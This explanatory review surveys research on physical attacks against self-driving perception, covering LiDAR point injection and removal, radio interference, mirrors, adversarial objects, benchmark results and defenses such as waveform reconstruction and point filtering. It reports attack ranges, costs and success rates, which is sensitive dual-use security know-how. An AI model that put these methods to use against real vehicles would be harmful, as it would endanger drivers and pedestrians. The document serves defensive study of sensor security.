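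Sato and colleagues then put the measured removal rates into a driving simulator, where Apollo drove toward a stationary car at 40 km/h. With the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios, all ten runs ended in a collision if the attack began 18 meters or more before the obstacle. If it began at 10 meters, Apollo nearly always stopped in time. With the XT32, Apollo never collided, whatever the distance.

### Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting

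Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighboring vehicles from interfering with one another. The protection they offer against attackers is a side effect, and its extent varies.

Timing randomization shifts each laser firing by a small, unpredictable amount. An attacker who misjudges the moment of firing by Δt misplaces the fake point by c·Δt/2. Neighboring points get different errors, so the points meant to form a fake car scatter along the beams. Sato and colleagues report errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 110 meters, depending on the LiDAR. Those figures look about twice too large, because their published firing times and formula give half as much. They used the larger errors to simulate attacks on object detectors, so they may have overestimated how well the weakest randomization works. For most of the LiDARs, the corrected error would still be several meters,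 enough to prevent an attacker from producing a chosen pattern.

Randomization stops synchronized injection and removal but not high-frequency removal, which does not depend on timing. It has few drawbacks, since it does not reduce range or increase the risk to eyes. Sato and colleagues recommend that all manufacturers adopt it and make the random shifts as large as possible.

Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR identify its own pulses. The XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement and vary the gap between them. The receiver accepts an echo only if its gap matches. An attacker who does not know the gap can still match it by chance, which is how 113 false points got through. That may be too few to hide a car, but about a hundred points in the right places are enough to make some detectors report a car that isn't there.

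A more elaborate fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules cap the laser power that a LiDAR may emit over a given time. If the LiDAR divides that power among N pulses, each has 1/N of the strength. Since the received power falls with the square of distance, the range shrinks by a factor of √N. A LiDAR that reaches 200 meters with one pulse would reach about 100 meters with four. Keeping each pulse at full strength would preserve the range but multiply the light that reaches a bystander's eye. Manufacturers could instead use a wavelength that the eye tolerates better, such as 1,550 nanometers, but the study did not include any LiDARs of that type.

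Two-pulse fingerprints have since proved weaker than they first appeared. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, described an adaptive form of high-frequency removal designed to defeat them. The receiver has to allow a small tolerance when it compares gaps. If the tolerance is Tα and the attacker's pulses are Tₐ apart, the chance that some pair of pulses matches is roughly

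min(1, Tα/Tₐ).

Once the attacker's pulses are closer together than the tolerance, a match is certain. But a laser that fires that fast heats up and soon becomes too weak to drown out the real echo. The adaptive attack therefore fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, and lets the laser cool for about 97 percent of each rotation. This is a gray-box attack because the attacker has to know roughly when the scan will pass the object, but not when the LiDAR will fire each pulse.

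In stationary tests, the attack removed 96 percent of the points from an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on the XT32, and all of them on the AT128, another LiDAR with fingerprinting. The ordinary high-frequency attack never removed more than about 20 percent on either. Outdoors, Apollo's detector failed to find a real car 12 meters from an XT32 in 98 percent of scans over 15 seconds. The attack weakens when it has to cover a wider area because the laser has less idle time. At 60 degrees, it removed only 38 percent of the XT32's points. A third fingerprinted model, the Mid-360, had such a loose tolerance that the ordinary attack was enough.

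Chip designers have begun to use fingerprints as a security feature. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) presents a LiDAR chip that selects new random parameters for every shot. The threat model assumes a strong attacker who knows how the defense works and can send pulses of any timing and strength, but cannot predict the parameters.

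### Attacks on moving vehicles

Until 2025, researchers had attacked LiDARs from at most 15 meters away, usually with both the attacker and the LiDAR stationary. Hitting a small sensor on the roof of an approaching car is much harder. At 100 meters, an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 meters off target.

Sato and colleagues solved this with a roadside device that finds the LiDAR by the infrared light the LiDAR emits and turns to follow it. A LiDAR has to emit light to measure anything, so it always reveals its position. The earlier method, an ordinary camera with a trained detector, already failed at 10 meters. The device's parts cost about $2,300, and the team also used about $11,000 worth of general laboratory equipment and computing, some of which an attacker could replace with cheaper devices.

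The road tests took place on a rented private road. A pedestrian stood 10 meters from the device and 2 meters outside the lane, and a human-driven car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h. The device began aiming when the car was about 110 meters away, but the published success rates start at 70 meters from the pedestrian, when the car had reached its test speed. An attack counted as successful if the object detector missed the pedestrian.

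The next table compares the results at 60 km/h with the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. That share follows from the detection rates that Sato and colleagues give.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, high-frequency attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, adaptive attack | AT128, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
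| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The ordinary high-frequency attack hid the pedestrian from the Horizon, which randomizes its timing, in at least 96 percent of scans until the car was 20 meters away. Sato and colleagues chose that distance because a car traveling at 60 km/h needs about 20 meters to brake, not counting reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds, so the aiming was evidently fast enough.

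The results for the adaptive attack on the AT128 are less clear. The attack hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 meters. Between 20 and 30 meters its success rate fell to 50 percent. Sato and colleagues attribute this to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses and so did not trigger the attack. But the detector missed the pedestrian just as often at that distance without an attack. Between 10 and 20 meters the attack raised the share of missed scans from 50 to 72 percent, but within 10 meters the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it. A better receiver, or a device that predicts the next scan from previous ones, might make the attack more reliable at short range.

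Synchronized injection also worked at 60 km/h, against a VLP-32c. The device placed a false wall on the road, with about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 meters away and about 250 at 50 to 60 meters. Injection doesn't have to be sustained as long as removal, because a false obstacle that lasts for a few scans may trigger hard braking.

None of these cars drove themselves, so Sato and colleagues also tested a complete self-driving system on a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under high-frequency removal, it drove into the inflatable at up to 5 km/h. In a second test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Autoware detected obstacles in these tests by grouping nearby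 points into clusters, and the removal attack left no compact group to find. Because this method uses no neural network, the collision did not depend on a weakness in a learned model.

The evidence for a high-speed crash therefore comes from two separate results. The attack hid pedestrians at 60 km/h while a human drove, and it caused a collision at walking pace while software controlled the vehicle. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that the attack would also cause a crash at high speed under software control. Nothing in their data contradicts this, but they did not test a production vehicle. Companies may have their own protections, and the team notified several of them before publication.

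The road tests also used a straight, flat road and required the attacker to know the LiDAR's height in advance, because the device could turn only from side to side. Hills or curves would require vertical aiming, which earlier researchers had managed only at low speed. The attacker must know the exact firing sequence for synchronized injection and the approximate scan timing for the adaptive attack, but neither for ordinary high-frequency removal. Attacking a vehicle with several LiDARs might require several devices, although often only one sensor covers each part of the scene.

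The high-frequency attacks leave a scatter of random points that rarely occurs in normal driving, so Sato and colleagues expect software to detect them easily. A vehicle that recognizes the attack can at least slow down. False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed this in *D-SLAMSpoof*, using moving patterns designed to disrupt localization.

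### Electromagnetic injection

An out-of-band attack can use radio waves to interfere with a LiDAR without going through the detector's lens. The wiring inside the LiDAR acts as an unintended antenna, and a strong signal at a suitable frequency induces voltages in it. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack on five commercial LiDARs with a 50-watt amplifier. Three were spinning models, and the other two steer their beams with tiny mirrors and are used on production cars. The attacker must know the LiDAR's model and test a similar unit beforehand to find which frequencies affect it, but needs no knowledge of the perception software.

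The effects depend on which circuit picks up the signal. In the receiver, moderate interference shifts the measured distances by up to about 10 centimeters, which barely affects object detectors. Stronger interference overwhelms the real echoes, so points disappear from the point cloud.

A radio signal can also make points vanish by causing a false fault in the LiDAR. LiDARs monitor their own temperature, voltage and motor speed, and shut down some functions if a value looks dangerous. During one attack, the temperature reading of a VLP-16 jumped between −200 and 150 degrees Celsius, while the true value was around 40, so the LiDAR discarded its points. Jin and colleagues distinguished false faults from an overwhelmed receiver by slowly reducing the radio signal. The points came back gradually when the receiver had been overwhelmed, and all at once when a false fault was responsible.

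Interference with the sensor that tracks the motor had a more lasting effect. The reported speed of the VLP-16 fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the unit switched itself off and stayed off after the attack ended, until someone restarted it. None of the laser attacks described above has an effect that persists in this way after the beam stops.

With the antenna 30 centimeters away, the VLP-16 and the RS-16, both spinning models, lost all their points, and the other three LiDARs lost part of the scan. The attack could also switch off the VLP-16 from 30 centimeters and the mirror-based RS-M1 from 50 centimeters. Jin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this to a vehicle waiting at a red light.

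Jin and colleagues also injected points by shaping the radio signal so that the receiver registered it as a series of laser echoes. On the VLP-16 they produced more than 16,000 false points, which formed a wall around almost the entire sensor. They report that this is five times the best laser result, but Sato and colleagues obtained 6,000 to 8,000 points on the same model, which makes the advantage two- or threefold if the LiDAR turned at the same speed in both studies. Radio waves reach the receiver whichever way it faces, while a laser works only when the detector faces the attacker.

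With precise timing, the radio attack could also draw the outline of a pedestrian on the VLP-16 and the RS-16. The RS-16 result is surprising because Jin and colleagues list that sensor as having timing randomization, which should prevent an attacker from producing a chosen pattern. Its randomization may be weak, since the Helios, from the same manufacturer, was the least random sensor in Sato and colleagues' study.

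The main limitation is distance. In outdoor tests with a VLP-16, the attack hid a car from any angle when the antenna was within 1.5 meters of the LiDAR, and from 5.5 meters at most when the antenna was nearly in line with the car. The antenna needs little aiming, and at one meter the attack still worked with it pointed 35 degrees to the side. Jin and colleagues also tested the attack in motion, at less than 10 km/h. A car following close to the victim stayed hidden in 87 percent of 500 scans, and a parked car that the victim passed while turning stayed hidden in 84 percent of 200. These results are for the VLP-16 only, and the study did not include an attack on a complete autonomous vehicle.

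A setup that cost less than $200 was enough for every electromagnetic attack tested except point injection on the VLP-16, once laboratory instruments had identified the right frequencies. However, these attacks are more straightforward to defend against than laser attacks, because metal shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires can keep radio signals out without blocking the light that the LiDAR needs. These defenses add cost and complexity, and the tests show that current standards for electromagnetic interference do not require enough protection.

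### Rebuilding a jammed scan

A LiDAR under a high-frequency laser attack still receives the real echoes, but it loses them because it normally keeps only the strongest peak in each measurement. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, April 2026) recovers the echoes from the full waveform, the record of light intensity over the whole listening period.

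The method requires a LiDAR that fires several lasers at once and has several receivers, as many modern ones do. An attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same times. Real echoes differ from one receiver to the next, because each laser hits a different spot. A neural network compares the receivers' waveforms and labels each moment as background, real echo or attack. The software then deletes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

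Subtracting the average of all the waveforms is simpler, but it left many false pulses in place and weakened real ones. In simulated attacks on two public driving datasets, subtraction put less than half of the points within half a meter of their true positions. With five receivers to compare, the network put 86 percent of the points within that distance on one dataset and 90 percent on the other, compared with about 3 percent with no defense. With a single receiver, the network still placed about 70 percent of the points correctly, but on one of the datasets an object detector found almost no objects in the result.

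Yoshida and colleagues then attacked a real LiDAR with 96 receivers that work simultaneously, which they had developed with a major supplier. They had trained the network only on simulated data. A standard detector found 92 percent of the hidden vehicles in the rebuilt scans when the LiDAR was stationary, and 73 percent when it was on a car moving at up to 30.5 km/h. In the stationary tests, detection was as good as without an attack. The moving tests have no such comparison because the team could not repeat the same drive without the laser, so the detector may have missed some of the other 27 percent even without an attack.

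The results cover vehicles but not pedestrians, who were part of the 2025 road tests. Yoshida and colleagues did not check how often the network creates false objects while driving, and they suggest switching it on only after a separate program has detected an attack. Their real-world tests used the ordinary high-frequency attack. They describe their simulated attack as stronger than both the ordinary and adaptive attacks, but its pulses were less frequent than those that defeated the XT32 and the AT128, so the defense remains unproven against the adaptive attack at full strength.

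It also requires hardware that can supply the waveform. Yoshida and colleagues expect most LiDARs to have this data internally. However, the usual automotive circuit that Guo describes records only when the signal crosses a threshold, so software cannot recover the full waveform from its output.

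## How object detectors respond to false scans and altered objects

Adding or removing points in a scan does harm only if it makes the object detector report a false object or miss a real one. Detectors respond very differently to the same altered scan. Much of the difference depends on how many scans they combine and on how researchers prepared their training data.

### Why a few points are enough

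*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple example, an early detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software. The software divides the ground within 60 meters of the vehicle into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, each about 23 centimeters wide. The neural network receives eight numbers for each cell, not the lidar points themselves. These are the greatest height of any point, the brightness of that highest point, the average height and brightness, the number of points, whether the cell is empty, and the cell's direction and distance.

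A LiDAR with 64 channels and 1,024 samples per turn produces at most 65,536 points per scan, so at least three quarters of the 262,144 cells are empty. One false point in an empty cell determines all six features that depend on points. In an occupied cell, a false point above all the real ones replaces the recorded maximum height and the brightness of the highest point, no matter how many real points the cell contains.

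The network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo keeps cells that score above 0.5, joins them into clusters, and reports a cluster as an object if its average confidence exceeds 0.1. An attacker may create an object by raising the scores of a few neighboring cells above 0.5, or delete one by lowering them below it.

Detectors also have to recognize real cars from very few scan points, because many cars are far away or mostly hidden. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, counted the points inside 28,242 boxes labeled "car" in KITTI, a dataset of driving scans that researchers often use for training. About 10 percent of the boxes held ten points or fewer, and 332 held none. A detector that learns to find these cars can also mistake a handful of false points for a car.

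### From optimized patterns to copied cars

Cao and colleagues first tried the obvious attack, which was to inject a wall or some other shape in front of the vehicle. Their laser could place points only within a strip 8 degrees wide, and Apollo never reported an obstacle. They then searched for a pattern that would work within that limit, an attack that later papers call Adv-LiDAR. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) summarizes the search as

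minimize L(x ⊕ t′), where t′ = Φ(T′) and T′ ∈ A.

Here x is the grid of features from the real scan, T′ is a set of false points, Φ converts points into grid features, and ⊕ merges the two grids. The loss L falls as Apollo becomes more confident that an obstacle is at the chosen place. The important part is A, the set of point patterns that the laser can produce, which Cao and colleagues modeled from measurements of their own equipment. Adv-LiDAR searches only within this modeled set, whereas an ordinary feature-level perturbation is constrained by a size limit ε.

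Solving this problem directly produced a false obstacle about 5 meters ahead in only 30 percent of cases, because the search often got stuck on patterns that no small change would improve. Starting the search from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75 percent. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another car waiting at an intersection. The attacker needed white-box access to the model.

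Later attackers needed to know less about the model because they could inject more points. The 2020 paper also introduced a black-box attack with 140 points arranged like the sparse return from a real vehicle. PLA-LiDAR (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a laser to replay recorded LiDAR returns from real objects, with up to 4,200 points. According to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), it made the detectors SECOND (2018) and PointPillars (2019) detect false objects 51 to 98 percent of the time.

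### Nine detectors under the same attacks

Most of these experiments used detectors that are now several years old. The ATLAS benchmark tests more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated its attacks on the Waymo Open Dataset, a set of recordings from self-driving cars, and took the strength of each attack from published hardware measurements. The benchmark has more than 460,000 scans, in twelve altered versions of 195 drives that last about 20 seconds each. Within each drive, blocks of 32 normal scans alternate with blocks of 32 attacked scans, so each attack lasts about 3.2 seconds.

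To inject false vehicles, the researchers copied the points of real vehicles from the dataset and pasted them into other scenes, 15 to 20 meters ahead of the car. Along each beam, the nearer surface hid whatever lay behind it, as it would in a real scan. The easy tests used 100 to 200 points, the medium tests 300 to 500, and the hard tests 500 to 1,000. The false vehicle moved with the car in half of the tests and stayed at a fixed place on the road in the other half.

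To test removal, they deleted points from a sector aimed at a real vehicle, 16 degrees high and between 10 and 60 degrees wide. They deleted 97 to 100 percent of the points in sectors up to 40 degrees wide and 90 percent in wider ones, using rates from Sato and colleagues' adaptive attack. These rates appear to be for the AT128. The same attack was much weaker against the XT32 in wide sectors.

An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that overlapped the phantom's true box by at least 0.7. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. A removal succeeded if no box overlapped the real vehicle by that much. The table gives the success rates for the hardest injection test with a fixed phantom and for two of the removal tests. Clean accuracy is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when the detector finds real objects and falls when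 it reports false ones.

| Detector | Scans combined | Clean accuracy | Injection, hard, fixed location | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
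| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The overlap rule is so strict that, for a car 4.5 meters long, a box of exactly the right size fails once it sits 80 centimeters too far forward. A phantom with a slightly misplaced box therefore counts as a failed injection, even though a real vehicle would probably brake for it. A real car with a badly placed box counts as hidden. The injection figures therefore probably understate the danger, while the removal figures probably overstate it. The removal figures also leave out scans in which the simulated laser failed to fire.

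When a 20-degree sector lost all its points, almost nothing helped the detectors find vehicles there. The 60-degree tests left a tenth of the points, which was enough for PTT to find half of the vehicles and CenterPoint about a quarter.

Injection succeeded less often, but few detectors rejected the phantoms outright. Injecting only 100 to 200 points in a fixed location had a success rate of 0.14 to 0.23. In most tests, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms had a confidence above 0.7, so raising the reporting threshold to 0.7 would not have removed them all. LoGoNet, which also uses camera images, did no better than the rest. It uses the images to enrich the LiDAR data but doesn't check whether they show a car in the same place.

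Phantoms that moved with the car worked less well, with a maximum success rate of 0.39. Distance may explain this gap more than movement does, since even detectors that use a single scan reported fixed phantoms more often. A fixed phantom starts farther away and reaches 15 to 20 meters only at the end of the attack.

### Clean accuracy, memory and pasted objects

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better clean accuracy resist removal attacks better but are more vulnerable to injection attacks. They ranked the nine detectors by robustness to each kind of attack and found a strong inverse relationship between the two rankings, with an R² of 0.87. That figure does not measure how either kind of robustness relates to clean accuracy.

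The number of scans a detector uses explains the results better than clean accuracy does. All four detectors that combine several scans had an injection success rate of at least 0.45 and a 60-degree removal rate below 0.60, and none of the single-scan detectors did. DSVT has almost the same clean accuracy as the best multi-scan detectors, but its results are close to those of the other single-scan detectors. CenterPoint-4f is less accurate than CenterFormer on clean data but was much more vulnerable to injection. The four multi-scan results aren't independent, though, because MSF and PTT both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes.

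Combining scans makes a parked car easier to detect because its points accumulate in the same place. Points from a phantom at a fixed location also accumulate, which may partly explain the higher injection rates.

Even so, these detectors depend mostly on the latest scan. In the 40-degree removal test, the attack hid the target from CenterPoint-4f about 47 percent of the time after one altered scan, and about 90 percent once all four scans in its memory were altered. The rate fell to about 15 percent after the first normal scan, although the other three scans were still altered. PTT recovered just as quickly with 31 altered scans in its history. An attacker therefore has to keep firing the laser to keep a car hidden.

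Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the vulnerability to injection. One is that false points build up in a detector's memory. The other is a common training method called ground-truth sampling, which copies the points of labeled objects from one training scene and pastes them into others. This gives the detector more examples and improves its accuracy on unaltered scans. But the resulting scans are often physically impossible. For example, an object may be visible behind a wall that should hide it. An injected car is also a set of object points added to a scene where the object never stood, so a detector trained this way has learned to report objects like it.

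To separate the two explanations, they added a memory module to PHiM, a detector that processes each scan in sectors as the LiDAR turns. The module uses the sectors it has already received to predict which parts of the scene contain objects. It then averages the prediction with the current reading and discards low-confidence places before the rest of the detector runs. Its memory covers only one scan, so false points from earlier scans can't build up in it.

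The module raised clean accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3 when both versions were trained on a twentieth of the data. The attack results followed the pattern seen across the nine detectors. Removal success fell in all six tests, by 2 percentage points on average, while injection success rose in five of six, by an average of 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that pasting is the more likely cause, since errors could not have accumulated over time.

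Pasting objects into the training data remains a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. It counts against the other explanation without testing pasting itself, and it rests on small differences in a single detector. A direct test would compare the same detector trained with and without pasted objects, but the study did not include one.

The simulation also assumes that the attacker can reproduce a recorded car precisely and hold it still. Sato and colleagues could not quite do this even on the VLP-16, the only LiDAR in their study that allowed chosen patterns. Zhang and colleagues say hardware tests are still needed to confirm the detectors' ranking.

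### A gap that looks like a car

Kobayashi and colleagues used a more direct test to trace a different weakness to training data. A car blocks LiDAR pulses, so every car leaves a gap in the ground points behind it. The researchers laid a flat mirror sheet several meters long on the road. The sheet reflected the pulses away, so the ground points disappeared, and some detectors reported a car on the empty sheet.

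The 332 empty boxes caused this. KITTI's annotators looked at camera images alongside the scans and labeled cars even where the LiDAR had recorded nothing. A detector trained on those labels can learn to classify a gap of the right size as a car.

To test whether the labels mattered, Kobayashi and colleagues relabeled KITTI so that only objects with LiDAR points counted, and trained PointPillars on the new labels. The attack became much less effective. It also failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, which already label only objects the LiDAR detected. Those datasets differ from KITTI in other ways too, but the test on relabeled KITTI isolates the effect of the labels.

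The attack's success also depends on the type of detector. In simulation, it succeeded every time against PointPillars between 11 and 21 meters, and almost every time against SECOND-IoU between 8 and 23 meters. Both detectors divide space into cells, and empty cells are part of their input. The attack never succeeded against PointRCNN, which classifies individual points, because a gap has no points to classify.

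On a real road, with a stationary LiDAR, the range was narrower. PointPillars reported a car in all 50 scans at 10 meters and in 98 percent at 15 meters, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 meters. SECOND-IoU did so in 98 percent of scans at 10 meters and rarely or never at the other distances. These counts include every detection with a confidence above 0.1, the default setting, and a vehicle might ignore the weakest ones. The effective range also depends on how the LiDAR's beams are spaced on the ground, so a sheet that works against one LiDAR model at 15 meters may not work against another. Rain, wind and passing cars can also stop the sheet from working.

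A simple defense is to count the points inside each reported box and reject boxes that contain too few. Kobayashi and colleagues' version ignores the bottom few centimeters of each box so that it doesn't count points from the road. With suitable settings, it blocked all 111 successful attacks they tried it on, and accuracy on KITTI barely changed. A high minimum count made PointPillars miss some real cars, but a camera-based detector running alongside it found them. The defense would not stop an attacker who injects a fake car, because the injected points fill the box.

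### Mirrors that add or remove objects

Upright mirrors can hide a real object as well as create a false one. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both on a car with an Ouster LiDAR on its roof. If a mirror sends a pulse off in a direction from which nothing returns, the LiDAR loses the point. If the pulse instead hits another surface and comes back by way of the mirror, the LiDAR assumes that it traveled in a straight line and reports a point at

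distance = (LiDAR to mirror) + (mirror to surface).

If an attacker places a mirror 5 meters from a LiDAR so that it reflects the laser pulses onto a wall 4 meters from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a wall 9 meters away, behind the mirror. The attacker does not need to know anything about the LiDAR's firing sequence or the detector. Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting don't help because the returning light is the LiDAR's own.

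Yahia and colleagues placed a 60-by-40-centimeter mirror between the parked car and a traffic cone 4 meters ahead to hide the cone. The cone disappeared from the scan at every mirror angle they tried. Autoware, the open-source driving software, marked the space as free because the mirror had redirected the beams to the road surface and the returns looked like more road. This makes the attack harder to notice than one that leaves a hole in the data. But they did not let the car drive itself toward the hidden cone, so the experiment does not show that the car would have hit the cone.

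In tests of false obstacles with Autoware in control, the size of the phantom depended on the area of the mirrors. With two square tiles, each 30 centimeters wide, the software reported an unknown object with low confidence. With four tiles, it reported a "car" with 65 percent confidence, and six tiles raised the confidence to 74 percent. The detector was CenterPoint, which had one of the lowest injection rates in ATLAS.

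In every successful attack, the car stopped for the phantom, and the angle of the mirrors determined when. At some angles the phantom appeared well before the turn, and at others only when the car was a few meters away, which caused abrupt braking. Yahia and colleagues do not say how many attempts failed. All the tests took place at 8 km/h in clear, dry weather, with LiDARs from one family. In a simulation at a higher speed, a car traveling at just over 25 km/h stopped within about a second and the car behind ran into it.

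Mirrors give the attacker less control than a laser does. The phantom is a reflection of a real object, so the attacker needs a suitable surface nearby for the mirror to reflect, and the reflection reaches the LiDAR during only part of the car's approach. The mirrors also remain at the scene as evidence. A second sensor may detect them. In these tests, a thermal camera showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on the warm road and detected nothing where the LiDAR showed a car.

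### Objects that hide a vehicle

An attacker can also mislead a detector with ordinary surfaces that the LiDAR measures correctly. Usually the attacker tries to hide a parked car by putting an object on or near it. The car's points stay in the scan, but the added object's points change the features around them so that the detector's confidence drops below its threshold.

Designing such an object is a harder version of the search for an adversarial example. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) describes the task as finding a mesh (a surface made of connected points) that can be physically built and that makes the detector miss its target across a range of scans. The attacker can't place points individually, because points appear only where the LiDAR's beams land, and those places change as the car approaches. Small details can fall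 between beams and be missing from the scan. Many researchers put the object on the target's roof, where a LiDAR can detect it from most directions.

The same paper criticizes the loss functions used in earlier work. Many detectors first propose many boxes and then refine them, and attackers often reused a loss that lowers only the confidence of the first proposals. This loss ignores the position and size of the boxes and does not suit single-stage detectors. Earlier results may therefore understate how much a well-designed object can affect other kinds of detector.

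Researchers have also used everyday objects to hide cars from detectors, by hovering drones or placing pieces of cardboard at positions computed in advance. Another attack adds altered scans to the detector's training data, so that a ball on a car's roof later causes the detector to miss the car. This attack is very effective but requires access to the training data.

*OBJVanish* (2025) extends the idea to people. It uses a text-to-3D model and adjusts the words for the action, object and pose until LiDAR detectors miss the person carrying or using the object. The result is a person with ordinary things, so nobody has to print a special shape. Combinations of several objects had the greatest effect. These findings matter even without an attacker, because people carry bulky things along roads every day.

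### Filtering out the added points

A car hidden from the detector still returns LiDAR points, so software can look for them. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that runs between the LiDAR and the detector.

The filter first looks for a car-sized cluster of points on the road ahead where the detector has reported nothing. If it finds one, a neural network estimates the surface of a car that could have produced part of the cluster. The network learns what cars look like instead of trying to recognize the attacker's object, because attackers can choose almost any object and cars vary much less. The filter then deletes every point too far from the estimated surface, but does not add the surface to the scan. It passes the cleaned scan to the detector, which makes the final decision.

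Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on KITTI scans against four attacks: two with specially shaped objects on the roof, one with boards hanging from drones, and one with the ball and altered training data. With no defense, the PIXOR detector found only 11 to 26 percent of the target cars. They tested the filter on scans in which the attack had worked, using 60 for each attack and distance. It recovered 88.3 to 95.0 percent of the hidden cars at distances of 10 to 50 meters.

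The filter took less than 0.06 seconds per scan, including the detector's running time. An earlier filter from the same group, which searched for the added points by trial and error, recovered 75.0 to 88.3 percent and took 2.1 to 3.2 seconds. A car moving at 60 km/h travels about 1 meter in 0.06 seconds and 35 to 53 meters in the time the earlier filter needed. A third method, which looks for the gaps that hidden objects leave in the scan, recovered 83.3 percent but took at least 17 seconds.

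Those times come from a powerful desktop computer. On a smaller computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, the filter and PIXOR together took 0.12 seconds. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second delivers a new scan every 0.1 seconds, so the system would slowly fall behind or have to skip scans, although Zhang and colleagues call this speed real-time. With PointPillars instead of PIXOR, the two steps took 0.09 seconds, which is just fast enough.

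The filter also worked on a real car with a VLP-32C lidar, although the samples were small, usually 30 scans per test. In three locations it recovered 86.7 to 93.3 percent of the hidden cars, using a network trained only on KITTI. The rates were about the same when the target was moving at 25 or 40 km/h. The filter recovered an SUV in 93.3 percent of scans but a van in only 80.0 percent, even after more training on both vehicle types.

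An attacker might use an object that was not in the filter's training data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, and it recovered 86.7 to 91.7 percent. When they trained it on random clusters of points instead of real attacks, it recovered 71.6 to 90.0 percent, with the lowest rates at long range. But none of these attackers knew about the filter. An attacker who did could try objects that follow the car's outline closely enough for the filter to keep their points.

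False alarms were rare in simulation. The filter caused the detector to mistake a bus shelter for a car in 2.1 percent of scans and a billboard for a car in 1.3 percent. At ten scans a second, the shelter would produce about one false detection every five seconds while in view. Whether the vehicle would brake depends on how long each error lasts, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

The filter cannot undo most of the other attacks. It starts from points that the detector has missed, so it cannot recover a car whose points have all been removed by a laser or a mirror. It also does not check cars that the detector has already reported, so it does not remove phantom cars created by an injected scan, a mirror or a gap in the road.

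## Attacks on depth cameras and on depth estimated from images

Many drones, robots and door-entry systems measure depth with cameras instead of LiDAR. A depth camera covers the whole scene at once, so an attacker does not have to synchronize with a scanning beam. The attacker needs to corrupt the calculation that turns light into distance, and that calculation differs by camera type.

### Stereo cameras

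A stereo camera calculates distance from how far a point shifts between the left and right images, so the distance is right only if the software matches the same point in both. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) cause a false match by aiming a separate bright light at each lens. Both lights appear in each image, but the one aimed at that lens is much brighter. The software matches the brightest spot in the left image with the brightest spot in the right, although they come from different lights.

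If the beams cross, with the left-hand light aimed at the right lens, the false pair has a larger shift than a real match would. The camera then reports an obstacle at

z′ = z·b ÷ (b + d),

where b is the spacing of the two lenses, z is the true distance to the lights and d is the distance between the lights. For lenses 12 centimeters apart and lights 1 meter apart, 4 meters away, the obstacle appears at 43 centimeters.

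Lens flare can also create a false match. The glass surfaces inside a lens reflect a little of any strong light, which leaves a faint green disc on the opposite side of the image from the light. The software can match the discs in the two images. Because their positions are mirrored, here the uncrossed beams make a nearby obstacle appear, at z·b ÷ (d − b), or about 55 centimeters in the same example. The discs can appear even when the lights are outside the camera's field of view.

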